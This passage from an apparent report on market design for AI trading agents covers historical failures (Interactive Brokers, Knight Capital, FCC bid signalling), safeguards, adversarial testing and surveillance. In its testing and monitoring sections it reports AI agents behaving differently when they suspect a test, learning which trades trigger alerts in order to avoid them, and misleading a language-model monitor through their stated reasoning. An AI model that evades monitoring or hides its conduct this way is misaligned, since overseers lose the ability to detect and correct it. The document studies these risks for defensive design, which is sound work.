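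A shell company may be unable to pay the difference, and its owner may have filed the lower bids through another company, so the auctioneer still needs a substantial deposit and a check on who owns the bidders. Australia's rules became more thorough. The Australian Government's *Radiocommunications (Spectrum Licence Allocation – 500MHz Band) Determination* (1996) has separate clauses on withdrawn bids, withdrawal penalties, default and what happens to defaulted lots.

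### Oil at minus $37.63

The main American oil futures contract obliges anyone who still holds it at expiry to take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma. By April 2020 the pandemic had cut demand and the tanks at Cushing were nearly full, so holders of the May contract paid others to take it. On 20 April the price fell from $17.73 a barrel to a settlement price of −$37.63. It was the first negative price in the contract's 37-year history, according to the CFTC's *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020).

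The exchange had issued notices about negative prices from 3 April and offered firms a system to test them on. The broker Interactive Brokers had not finished changing its software, and its customers held contracts that paid out in cash on the same settlement price. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), the firm's data system rejected negative prices as errors. Customers could not see the price, enter an order below zero or close their positions. The credit system did not receive the prices either, so it overvalued accounts and failed to close those that had run out of money.

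The firm's margin formula had a quieter fault. Margin is the money a customer must have available to open a position. For a contract on 1,000 barrels at price *P*, the software required

$$M = \min(1000P,\; 8462.50)$$

in dollars. The cap seems reasonable, since a buyer cannot lose more than the purchase price if prices stop at zero. At $20 a barrel, the margin was $8,462.50. At one cent it was $10, and a customer who bought at that price and held to settlement lost $37,640. The flaw let customers open more than three times as many contracts as the normal margin would have allowed.

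An agent whose losses stop at its account balance would like this formula very much. It could risk $10 for a gain of $990 if oil recovered to $1, and leave the broker with the rest of any loss. Interactive Brokers compensated 272 customers for more than $82.57 million and paid a penalty of $1.75 million. The missing rule is:

> Every system must accept any price that the exchange accepts, and margin must cover the largest plausible loss however low the price is.

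### Knight Capital's order router

The American broker Knight Capital used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. The function originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

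On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

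Knight had several chances to stop the faulty program. Its systems sent 97 emails mentioning the old function before the market opened, but staff did not normally read such messages. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a limit of $2 million, which the program would have passed in about a second at its average rate, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders and so could not stop them. Staff had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it traded, and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too.

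Nine months earlier, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking which others might act on wrong data. The missing rule would have covered both the router and causes nobody had thought of:

> Orders sent for a customer must never total more than the customer asked for, and software must disconnect any program that breaks this rule or exceeds its position limit.

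The first half is an invariant, like the rule that every bid in the book must be lower than every offer. A program can check it before each order is sent.

### Price limits and position limits

Safeguards are rules too, so a designer has to ask the same eight questions about each one and work out who would gain from triggering it.

A price limit rejects orders outside a permitted range. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) uses one in a simulated Chinese-style share market, where orders and trades must stay within 10% of the previous day's closing price. Price limits stop typing errors and slow panics. But suppose frost raises the value of a crate from £20 to £30 overnight. The limit allows £22 on the first day, £24.20 on the second, and does not reach £30 until the fifth. Anyone who buys at £22 on the first day gains £8 a crate, so fast agents race for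 the front of the queue. They profit at the expense of growers whose programs are still selling at the market price.

A position limit caps what one operator may hold, and the venue applies it when an order arrives. The limit has to count unfilled orders as well as holdings. Otherwise an agent with room for 100 crates can post ten bids for 100 each and own 1,000 when a falling market fills them all. Knight's limits for its trading groups left out unfilled orders.

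A holding limit set in money can also force honest traders to sell. Suppose the limit is £20,000 and a grower holds 1,000 crates worth £20 each. If the price rises to £21, the grower is over the limit and has to sell 48 crates. An agent that expects this sells first, then buys back after the forced sale has pushed the price down. The exchange can avoid this by setting the limit in crates, or by letting traders who are over the limit keep what they hold but not buy more.

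### Halts that traders rush to beat

A trading halt pauses trading for everyone so that people can check the news and post new offers. On the oil exchange, a move of 15% within 60 minutes stopped trading for two minutes. This rule halted the May contract more than 30 times on 20 April 2020, beginning shortly before 1 p.m. as the price approached zero. A percentage trigger becomes very sensitive near zero, because 15% of $10 is $1.50 but 15% of 10 cents is only 1.5 cents. The halts did not prevent the fall, and perhaps should not have, because storage really was short.

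Halts can also speed up the fall they are meant to interrupt. Suppose the apple exchange halts trading if the price drops from £20 to £17, and the price is now £17.50. A holder expects a price of £16 after a halt and £18 without one. If the chance of a halt is *h*, holding is worth 18 − 2*h* pounds, so selling now is better whenever *h* is above 25%. Each sale brings the price closer to £17 and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next holder a reason to sell. Learning agents caught in a few halts would start selling earlier.

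A halt can even help a manipulator. If the contract settles on the last trade before noon on Friday, an agent that will gain from a low price can sell until the price reaches £17 at 11:57. A five-minute halt then prevents anyone from buying the price back up before noon. The exchange should reopen with an auction and settle on a price from after the halt.

A market can crash too quickly to trigger a trading halt. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three language models responded to market news and used the models' decisions to drive hundreds of agents in a simulated share market. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because all the agents sold everything within one decision cycle. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large shares did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. On real exchanges, the price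 must stay at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds before that pause starts, and a crash can be over by then.

### Stop switches

A stop switch cancels a single participant's orders and blocks new ones when its agent loses too much, sends too many orders or stops responding. Wang and Saxena's results support this approach. Even without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like that of 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Adding hard loss limits outside the language model and an automatic freeze that did not wait for it removed both this effect and the headline crashes. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes such a freeze, and none of the seven with published code enforces a position or loss limit outside the model. These are research designs, though, and a broker may add its own limits.

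The switch that stops an agent has to be outside it, because a model that has misread the news may also misjudge whether to stop. But other agents can exploit the switch if they can guess what triggers it. Suppose a dealer holds 500 crates and its switch trips after a loss of £500. A rival that pushes the price down by £1 a crate removes the dealer from the market, and can then buy from the remaining sellers at a lower price. Keeping the thresholds private and varying them between dealers makes this harder.

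Venues often cancel a trader's orders when its connection fails, and an agent can misuse this safeguard. A spoofer could post a false bid, sell to the buyers it attracts, and then cut its own connection so that the venue cancels the bid. Conduct rules should therefore count these cancellations like any others.

### Cancelled trades as free options

Venues may cancel trades at prices that are obviously wrong. Suppose the apple exchange cancels a trade if the price was more than 10% from the market price and either side asks within 30 minutes. Crates trade at £20, and a weather forecast is due in 20 minutes. There is a one in four chance of frost, which would raise the price to £26. Otherwise the price will fall to £18.

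An agent deliberately buys 1,000 crates at £22.10, just outside the 10% range. If the forecast is frost, it keeps them and gains £3,900. If not, it reports the purchase as an error and gets its money back. Its expected profit is £975. Without the right to cancel, the same purchase would lose £2,100 on average.

The seller bears the cost of the cancellation. It may have bought 1,000 crates at £20 each to replace the ones it sold, and after the cancellation it is left with crates worth £18 each, a loss of £2,000. Sellers who have lost money this way will post fewer offers on turbulent days, when buyers need them most.

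Adjusting the price is safer than cancelling the trade. If the exchange changes £22.10 to £22, the edge of the permitted range, the agent recovers only 10p a crate and the seller still has a sale. The exchange should also adjust every trade outside the range automatically, so that nobody can wait for news before deciding whether to complain. This is less generous than cancelling to a person who types £220 instead of £22, because they still have to buy apples they may not want, but the error costs them £2 a crate instead of £200.

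### Uniform limits or limits tied to behaviour

All these safeguards apply the same thresholds to everyone. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, argue that regulators should target kinds of behaviour instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or turnover. They trained three types of learning agent on the hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. A "rational" agent lost reward for volatility and frequent trading, a "manipulator" earned a bonus for frequent trading, and a "herd-follower" earned a bonus for following recent price movements.

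The herd-followers had hours of heavy loss most often, but in short spells, while the manipulators had the fewest such hours, in the longest spells. The rational agents that traded had the most volatile returns, although their returns relative to risk were the steadiest. A limit on volatility would therefore have restricted the agents that caused the least concern.

The evidence for this is weak. Aldridge and colleagues trained the agents separately on recorded prices, so not even the "manipulator" could affect the market or another agent. They tested no limits of either kind, relied on single training runs and read the charts by eye. Two of the rational agents learned to hold nothing.

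Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, makes a stronger case with a mathematical model in which trades do move prices. Each period's price change is

$$r_t = \beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

where sgn is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall, and η is random news with standard deviation *s*. If β is positive, agents follow the last movement; if it is negative, they trade against it. Reversing the sign of β changes neither the volatility nor the amount of trading. But when β equals *s*, another fall follows a fall 84% of the time, and a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. When β is −*s*, the figures are 16% and 1.2 periods. No limit on volatility or volume can tell these markets apart.

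A venue can distinguish them by counting how often a price movement continues in the same direction. If β is a tenth of *s*, about 2,700 observations are enough to find the sign of β with at most a 5% chance of error, which is under two days of minute-by-minute prices in a market that never closes. In the cryptocurrency data, however, hourly returns showed no significant tendency to continue or reverse. Bad hours clustered because volatility came in spells, which the model leaves out. The count also describes the whole market, so it does not identify the agents responsible.

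In the model, payments work better than prohibitions. A uniform fee can discourage traders from joining a herd, but it never makes trading against the herd profitable, whereas a rebate for dealers who take the other side does. Even with the rebate, the dealers all leave at once when enough money follows the trend, and they return only after much of that money has gone. An operator with two accounts could also collect the rebate by trading with itself. Keeping the rebate below the fee that the other side pays makes this unprofitable.

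Rules that classify agents by their behaviour work well for fees and rebates, where a wrong classification costs somebody a few pence. They work poorly for emergency stops, because an agent can learn to resemble a favoured type and a faulty program doesn't fit any type. Knight's router was neither following a trend nor manipulating anyone, so a venue would have needed a simple limit on size to stop it.

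## Testing the rules with adversarial agents before opening

A list of edge cases covers only the questions its authors thought to ask. Before opening, a venue can look for the remaining problems by proving some statements about its rules and letting programs attack the others in a simulated market. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the invariants and prove that the matching engine, the software that applies the matching rule, never breaks them.
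2. Build a simulated market around that software and fill it with a mixture of ordinary agents.
3. Add adversaries, each of which tries to break one rule.
4. Let the other agents change their strategies in response, and measure the market again.
5. Repair the rules and start again, because a repair can break something that used to work.

### What a proof covers

Inverso and colleagues sort market properties into four classes, which need different tests.

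| Class | Example on the apple exchange | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Core mechanism | Every bid in the book is lower than every offer | Proof |
| Strategic | Nobody profits from posting false bids | Adversarial agents |
| Market quality | The gap between the best bid and offer stays below £1 | Simulation, after the agents have adapted |
| Empirical regularity | Extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve predicts | Comparison with real prices, mainly to check the simulator |

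Some properties fall between the first two classes. For example, honest bidding in a second-price auction is a behaviour, but we can prove from the payment rule alone that no other bid does better.

Cervesato, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework*, proved the core property in the table for a simple order book. They checked that no single step can break it. An empty book satisfies it. A new bid enters the book only if it is below every offer, because otherwise the engine would have matched it. Trades and cancellations only remove orders, so they never narrow the gap between the best bid and the best offer. The property therefore holds after any sequence of orders. They also proved that every trade takes place at the best bid or the best offer, but left price-time priority for later work.

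A proof like this covers only the order types in the model. Suppose the apple exchange lets growers peg a bid to the price on a neighbouring exchange. If the neighbour's price rises, the bid can move above an offer without any new order arriving, and the proof no longer applies. Real exchanges use hundreds of order types, and Cervesato and colleagues say violations often come from unforeseen interactions between them.

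A market can satisfy an invariant and still be useless. For example, an engine that rejects every order never has a bid above an offer, so the designer also has to specify which trades the engine must make. Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) do this in *Double Auctions* for auctions that collect orders and then match them all at once. They call a result fair if no order trades until every better-priced order, and every earlier order at the same price, has traded in full. They call it uniform if everyone trades at one price.

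A designer cannot always combine a uniform price with the largest possible volume. Suppose two buyers bid £24 and £20 for one crate each, and two sellers offer one crate each at £18 and £22. At any single price, only one crate can trade. With separate prices, the £24 bid can match the £22 offer and the £20 bid can match the £18 offer, so two crates trade. But if the traders bid and offer honestly, the single trade creates £6 of value, while the two trades create only £4 in total. Most share exchanges choose a uniform price for their opening auctions and then seek the largest volume possible at one price.

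Garg and colleagues proved that fairness and this volume requirement together determine how much of each order trades. A program can therefore check an exchange by comparing its trades with those of a verified engine. They checked one day's trading in 100 large companies' shares at a real stock exchange, and the program reported violations for three of the companies. In each case, the exchange had left a sell order unmatched even though the order had no minimum price. The order's last update had the same price as the auction and the same time to the microsecond, so the exchange's own software had probably created the update. These were probably not real violations, but the check revealed behaviour that the published rules did not explain.

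Written rules can also contradict themselves. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, examined the public description of a dark pool, a private venue that does not display its order book, run by the bank UBS. They sell verification software, and the study is partly an advertisement for it, but readers can check its main example by hand. Three orders have the same price:

- Order 1 is an ordinary order that arrived at time 237.
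- Order 2 also arrived at 237, but is a conditional indication, a message that the sender might be willing to trade.
- Order 3 is a smaller conditional indication that arrived at 236.

Order 1 goes before order 2, because ordinary orders have priority when price and time are equal. Order 2 goes before order 3, because the rules rank conditional indications by size before time. But order 3 is older than order 1, so order 1 does not go before it. No ranking satisfies all these rules, and which order trades first may depend on how the trading system sorts them. The checking software found the contradiction within two seconds. Ignatovich and Passmore did not have access to the live system, which may have followed different rules.

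They also describe a proof that compares two runs of a market. If the runs differ only in ways that are irrelevant under the published rules, the same orders must trade in both. A venue for AI agents could use this to prove that changing an operator's name never changes who trades.

### Adversaries with one rule each

A spoofer can satisfy every invariant in the engine, so the venue needs agents that look for profit. Ordinary trading profit is a poor reward for an adversary, because the agent will exploit the most profitable gap and stop looking. On the apple exchange, the £480 a day from offers at £900 would distract it from a trick worth £50. Each adversary should therefore have its own target:

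- For the payment for posting offers, it earns whatever it collects, minus a penalty for each crate it trades.
- For the settlement price, it earns the distance it moves the price from the crates' simulated value.
- For the trading halt, it earns a reward for each halt it causes, minus its trading losses.

These targets suit a learning agent. A language-model adversary can instead read the rulebook and propose a sequence of orders. The simulator then runs those orders, because the model may be wrong about what would happen. The model's instructions should explicitly ask it to exploit the rules, since such instructions made agents in BazaarBench cheat more.

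After the adversaries have tested each rule separately, they should test the rules in pairs. Nine rules make only 36 pairs, so the venue can test them all. The trading halt and the noon settlement price are an obvious pair to start with. Some adversaries also need holdings outside the market, since an agent with none has no reason to lose money to move a benchmark. The venue should save every successful attack as a script and rerun it whenever the rules change.

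### Letting the other agents respond

An attack that works against agents with fixed strategies may fail once they adapt, or it may spread. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates which will happen. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes it as a way to study situations that are too complicated for equations but that a simulator can reproduce. The analyst does the following:

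1. Choose a few strategies and simulate the market with different mixes of them.
2. Record the average profit of each strategy in each mix.
3. Find an equilibrium, a mix in which no agent would earn more by switching strategy.
4. Train a new agent to earn as much as possible against that mix.
5. If it earns more than the existing strategies, add its strategy to the table and repeat. Otherwise stop.

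Suppose many agents on the apple exchange trade in pairs. At first they can only post genuine offers or wait for others to post. The table gives made-up figures for an agent's average daily profit in pounds. The last row and column come later.

| Agent's strategy | Other agent posts | Other agent waits | Other agent posts false bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post genuine offers | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Wait | 44 | 20 | 12 |
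| Post false bids | 50 | 34 | 10 |

If everyone posts, waiting pays better (£44 against £40). If everyone waits, posting does (£32 against £20). The two strategies earn the same when a share *q* of the agents post, where

$$40q + 32(1-q) = 44q + 20(1-q)$$

This gives *q* = 3/4, and every agent earns £38. The analyst now trains a new agent against a market in which three-quarters of the agents post and a quarter wait. The new agent discovers false bids, which earn 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 34 = £46, so the analyst simulates the missing combinations to fill in the rest of the table.

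In the new equilibrium, half the agents post genuine offers and half post false bids. Both strategies earn £30, and an agent that waited would earn £28. The spread of false bids has cut everyone's profit by £8. A test that ended when the adversary first succeeded would have shown one agent earning £46 but not the damage to the others.

The table can also show how large a penalty has to be. False bids first appeared because they earned £8 more than the other strategies, so a penalty that averages more than £8 a day keeps them out of the equilibrium. If the exchange catches an agent on one day in ten, the fine has to exceed £80.

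Real studies are much larger. In their spoofing study, Wang and colleagues ran thousands of simulations for each mix of strategies. With ten strategies, 28 interchangeable traders can divide among them in about 124 million ways, far too many to simulate. The researchers therefore approximated some of the 28-trader markets with a four-player game, which has only 715 combinations. When one player tries a new strategy, that player represents a single trader, and each of the other three represents nine of the remaining 27. The approximation works well if profits change smoothly as a strategy becomes more common. It could miss a trick that needs exactly two accounts, because no combination represents exactly two traders using the same strategy.

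Analysts once had to invent each new strategy themselves. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) credits Steve Phelps and colleagues with first automating this step in 2006, using a search modelled on evolution. In 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning for the same step. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues turned the whole iterative process into a general method called policy-space response oracles. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) explains that each round trains a new agent for every player over many simulated games, with opponents drawn at random from the current solution.

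Wang and colleagues warn that any equilibrium found this way is provisional, since an untried strategy could upset it. In the example, the first equilibrium looked stable until the analyst added false bids. A venue should therefore run the search several times from different starting strategies, and should not take a search that finds no exploit as proof that none exists.

### An exploit in one session in 10,000

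Ordinary simulated trading is a slow way to find rare exploits. If an exploit turns up in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* independent sessions all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the exploit appears in each session with probability *p* = 1/10,000, 3,000 test sessions will miss it 74% of the time. The venue needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. In a live market with a million sessions a day, the exploit would appear about 100 times daily, assuming nobody learns from it. A learning agent that profits once will probably use the exploit again, and its operator may copy it.

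A clean test is therefore weak evidence. If none of *n* sessions shows an exploit, the venue can be 95% confident only that the exploit rate is below about 3/*n* per session. After 3,000 clean sessions, that limit is one in 1,000, which would still allow 1,000 exploits a day in the live market.

The venue can use the same calculation to decide how large a market to open. Suppose it has run 30,000 test sessions without an exploit, so exploits probably occur in fewer than one session in 10,000. If position limits keep the loss from each exploit below £500, and the venue can bear an average loss of £1,000 a day, it can start with 20,000 sessions a day. The estimate is reliable only if live agents resemble the ones in the test.

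An adversarial agent trained to look for exploits makes an exploit show up more often in testing. If training raises the rate from one session in 10,000 to one in 100, about 300 test sessions give a 95% chance of seeing it. But the training also takes sessions, and the agent has to come across the exploit before it can learn to repeat it.

Rewarding partial progress can help an adversarial agent find exploits much faster. Suppose an exploit takes five orders in the right sequence, with ten possibilities for each. An agent that tries sequences at random finds the right one about once in 100,000 attempts. If the simulator rewards each correct order and lets the agent continue from there, the agent needs at most ten attempts per order, or 50 in all. Because the designer doesn't know the steps of an undiscovered exploit, the的simulator can instead reward likely signs of one, such as any movement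 in the settlement price. The designer can also start sessions in conditions where exploits are more likely, such as two minutes before settlement or with the price near zero.

A directed search can show that an exploit exists, but not how often ordinary agents would find it by chance. If the search finds nothing, either the rules are sound or the adversary is weak. The designer can tell which by testing the adversary on copies of the rules with known loopholes planted in them. An adversary that finds only two of ten planted loopholes has probably missed real ones too.

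### The CAT tournaments

From 2007 to 2011, researchers tested market designs against each other in a contest called CAT, short for catallactics, the science of economic exchange. Entrants designed the markets, whereas in the usual trading contest they write traders for a fixed market. *Overview of CAT* (Cai, Gerding and colleagues, 2009) explains that entrants decided what fees to charge, which offers to accept, when to match them and at what price. The organisers supplied the traders, whose strategies stayed hidden and could change during the game. Each trader chose one market a day, based on the markets' fees and its own past profits.

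The official rules include an example that shows why fees mattered. A buyer who values an item at $90 and a seller who values it at $80 trade at $86. The market charges each of them $2 for the offer, $5 for the trade and 10% of their profit, which comes to $7.40 for the buyer and $7.60 for the seller. The buyer gains only $4 from the trade before fees and the seller $6, so both would have done better not to trade. Traders who learn from experience would soon leave a market with these fees.

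In the first TAC Market Design Competition, a market's score combined its share of all traders, its share of all the markets' profits, and the proportion of its offers that led to a trade. The official rules noted that a market could raise this proportion by refusing offers that were unlikely to succeed. Niu, Cai and colleagues built a market called MetroCat around this idea, which they describe in *An Analysis of Entries in the First TAC Market Design Competition*. MetroCat rejected any offer with less than a 50% estimated chance of a match. It charged nothing for registration, so traders who seldom traded stayed and counted towards its share of traders.

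The organisers had not entered MetroCat in the 2007 contest, but they later ran it against eight of the entries. The table shows some of the average daily scores from contests between two markets.

| Market (place in 2007) | Against IAMwildCAT | Against PSUCAT | Against PersianCat | Against MetroCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAMwildCAT (1st) | – | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| PSUCAT (2nd) | 0.57 | – | 0.74 | 0.54 |
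| PersianCat (6th) | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.43 |
| MetroCat (not entered) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | – |

In one-on-one contests between markets, IAMwildCAT beat PSUCAT, PSUCAT beat PersianCat, and PersianCat beat IAMwildCAT. PersianCat's winning margin is small enough to be luck, since each score is an average over only ten runs. Even so, a ranking from a single tournament depends on who entered. When all the markets competed together and the successful ones got more trading days in the next round, IAMwildCAT won as long as MetroCat was absent. With MetroCat present, IAMwildCAT lost trading days faster than the other entrants after the first round.

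MetroCat beat all eight entries, but its designers had chosen the 50% threshold because it worked best in a game similar to the 2007 contest. Its advantage might have been smaller with other traders. In *How specialised are specialists?*, Robinson, McBurney and Yao (2010) tested entries from 2008 and 2009 in varied conditions and found that an entry's performance could depend on the traders and rival markets it faced.

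Automated design runs the same risk. Niu, Cai and Parsons (2010), in *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism Design*, had a program assemble markets from known rules and keep the combinations that scored well in CAT games. The best ones beat strong earlier entries. They also had good economic properties when they ran without competitors, which suggests that their wins were not only a result of tuning to familiar opponents.

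The contest seems to have produced better markets over time. In *An overview and evaluation of the cat market design competition*, Miller, Niu and colleagues (2018) played the winners against each other and found clear and consistent improvement. A venue can encourage the same progress by keeping some trading agents secret from its designers and using them only for a final test. If the designers try 20 versions of the rules on these agents and choose the best, they have begun to tune the rules to these agents too, and the next final test needs new ones.

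### Central banks' simulations

A venue usually simulates only its own market, but trouble can start in another. Suppose an agent holds £500 of shares and apple contracts, bought with £100 of its own money and £400 of borrowed money, and its lender limits its holdings to five times its own money. If share prices fall and the holdings drop to £450, the agent has only £50 of its own left and must sell £200 of holdings to get down to £250. It may sell shares, which pushes their price down further, or it may sell apple contracts first. A simulation of the apple exchange alone would leave out the fall in share prices that caused the sale of apple contracts.

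Central banks are better placed to study such connections. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, has launched a simulation project with European central banks. The July 2026 opinion article on Advisor Perspectives describes neither the project's design nor any results, so it is too early to say what the project can detect. The Bank of England has its own simulations of agents in a crisis.

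A central bank cannot realistically simulate agents it knows nothing about, so it would help if regulators required information about agents' objectives, testing and trading limits, as the article recommends. The article also recommends limits on borrowing. In the example, an agent with £250 of its own and £250 of borrowed money would still have £200 of its own after the fall. Its £450 of holdings would be well within the lender's limit, so it would not have to sell any.

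### Why a tested market may still surprise its designer

Inverso and colleagues object that simulation only samples what a market can do. Ten orders can arrive in about 3.6 million sequences, and 20 in more than two billion billion. They argue for formal models that cover whole classes of behaviour, but their paper contains no proofs about strategic behaviour. For most strategic questions, nobody has a proof, and simulation is the only practical test.

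Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing a strategic question with an invariant, a condition that the software always enforces. For example, they can cap the payment for posting offers at £5 a day per operator. It is much easier to prove that the software enforces this cap than to prove that no agent will find a way to abuse the payment, and the cap limits the damage from any abuse, including kinds that nobody has simulated. It also limits the reward for honest dealers, so it works best for small incentives.

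Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test, as the models in Vending-Bench often did. A venue can measure this by running the same agents twice, once with clear signs of a simulation and once with live prices, realistic delays and ordinary account names. If the agents cheat more in the obvious simulation, the test may exaggerate the danger. If they cheat less, the venue should expect worse conduct after opening. The comparison fails if an agent recognises both versions as tests.

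This matters less for adversaries, because they already have instructions to misbehave, although a model might still hold back. Learning agents that only see prices and profits can't recognize a test, but they can exploit any difference between the simulator and the live market. For example, if the simulator fills every order instantly, they may learn a strategy that fails when orders take time to fill.

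Such details can change which strategies look best. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) found that the ranking of well-known trading programs changed when they ran in parallel. In a simulator where programs take turns, a slow program loses nothing by taking longer to compute, but when they run in parallel, a faster one can take the trade first. The number of agents matters too, as it did in Magentic Marketplace. The final tests should therefore use the venue's real software, realistic delays and as many agents as the venue expects in its first weeks.

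## Monitoring the live market and changing the rules

Agents will do things in the live market that no test agent did, however thoroughly a venue has tested its rules. The venue then has to notice the new strategy, judge whether it does harm, and decide what happens to the profits already made from it, all of which requires good records.

| Record | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
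| Every order, change and cancellation, including those that failed | Whether large bids vanished just after a sale |
| Every message between agents | Whether sellers agreed on a price |
| The operator behind each account, and its other accounts | Whether a loss in one account paid off in another |
| The agent's version, model and instructions | Whether the conduct began after an update |
| The version of the rules in force | Whether the conduct was allowed at the time |

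The records are most useful when the venue can link them. In the simulated market of *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), some agents launched an asset, promoted it to others and then sold their holdings. The scheme left traces in messages, the followers' purchases and later account balances. A program that checked individual transactions without access to the messages intervened more on these schemes than on other trading, but it did not block most of the events.

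### Telling an exploit from good trading

High profits alone are weak evidence that a trader is exploiting a loophole. On the apple exchange, the trader with the traffic camera and the program that bought one crate at 11:59 both made money. But the trader bought before a lasting price rise, while the program overpaid for its crate and profited only through the settlement rule.

An exchange can look for those differences in everyone's trading. Another warning sign is orders that bunch at a boundary in the rules, such as the last minute before settlement or a bid size of exactly 100 crates. Innocent trading can also produce each of these signs. For example, a grower who hedges a harvest may lose money on the contract every year and still find the hedge worthwhile.

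The exchange can also replay the day's orders under a slightly different rule to see where each trader's profit came from. If it moves the settlement time from noon to 12:05 in the replay, the camera trader's profit hardly changes and the other program's disappears. However, the other program would have adapted if the rule had really been different.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100,000 agents trade on an exchange and ten of them are exploiting a loophole. An alert catches 90% of the exploiters each day and wrongly flags 1% of the honest agents. The share of alerts that are correct is

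$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 99{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

The exchange gets nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If it suspended every agent it flagged, it would soon lose most of its honest customers.

Waiting for repeated alerts greatly reduces false alarms. If the exchange investigates only agents flagged on at least three days out of five, it still catches an exploiter 99% of the time. If honest agents are flagged at random, one reaches three alerts about once in 100,000 cases, so the exchange would investigate ten exploiters and one honest agent. In practice, honest agents' alerts are not random, because a dealer who cancels many orders for good reasons will trigger the same alert every day. A person therefore still has to review the cases.

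Language models can help monitor the market, but a trading agent's explanation of its orders may mislead them. *ReguSim* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable reviewed 128 orders that had broken a simulated market's rules. It wrongly approved eight when it saw only the order, the rules and the state of the market, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning. The number fell to two when it was told to check each order explicitly. All its mistakes concerned limits on holdings or borrowing, which ordinary software can calculate.

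Agents may also learn to avoid alerts. In AFM's worst scenario, self-learning systems work out which behaviour triggers an alert and which trades are easiest to justify. An alert that immediately blocks an order shows a learning agent where the threshold is, so immediate blocking suits limits that can be public anyway, such as position limits. For other alerts, the exchange can regularly replay the attacks it saved during testing and count how many its monitoring misses.

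### Coded bids for radio licences

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile services in 493 numbered areas. It took bids on all of them in rounds, and after each round it published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to six or seven figures, so the last three digits cost almost nothing, and some bidders used them to give the number of an area.

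*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how USWest used its bids to warn McLeod off the license for Rochester, Minnesota, which was area 378. McLeod also held the highest bid for Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. USWest, which had shown no recent interest in Waterloo, bid $313,378 for it. The last three digits linked the bid to Rochester, showing McLeod that it was retaliation. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester once more, USWest retaliated in another Iowa town with a bid of $62,378, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

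Finding such bids took a lot of checking. Cramton and Schwartz used a program they wrote to search the auction's 23,157 bids for retaliation, and found 559 candidates from after round 40. They eventually confirmed 37 bouts of signalling or retaliation, some involving several bids. The signalling bidder got the licence it wanted in 19 of the 37.

The cost to the government is hard to estimate. Cramton and Schwartz put the loss on the contested licences at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They suspect that the threat of retaliation also kept other prices down. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. In the two frequency blocks open to everyone, these six paid an average of $2.52 per resident, compared with $4.34 for the others. Without Sprint, which paid unusually high prices, the others' average falls to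 $3.58.

One of the six, Mercury, wanted Lubbock, Texas (area 264), and its rival High Plains wanted Amarillo (area 013). Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock and then $1,615,264 for Amarillo. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock and asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury under a rule against disclosing bidding strategies. The FCC's staff replied during the auction that they had not reached a view.

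After the auction, the FCC fined Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 per signal, according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. Mercury said that the practice was common and that the rule did not cover it. In 1998 the FCC withdrew the fine because bidders had not had fair notice. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the award of the Lubbock licence to Mercury in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002). The judges thought that the rule "probably did prohibit" the signals, but accepted that the FCC could reasonably call it ambiguous.

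The Justice Department (1998) sued Mercury and two other bidders under general law over the coded bids, which it described as invitations not to compete. All three settled without admitting or denying guilt and agreed not to divide up markets in future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998).

### What to do about a strategy nobody foresaw

A venue in the FCC's position can let the result stand, cancel it, penalise the operator or only change the rule.

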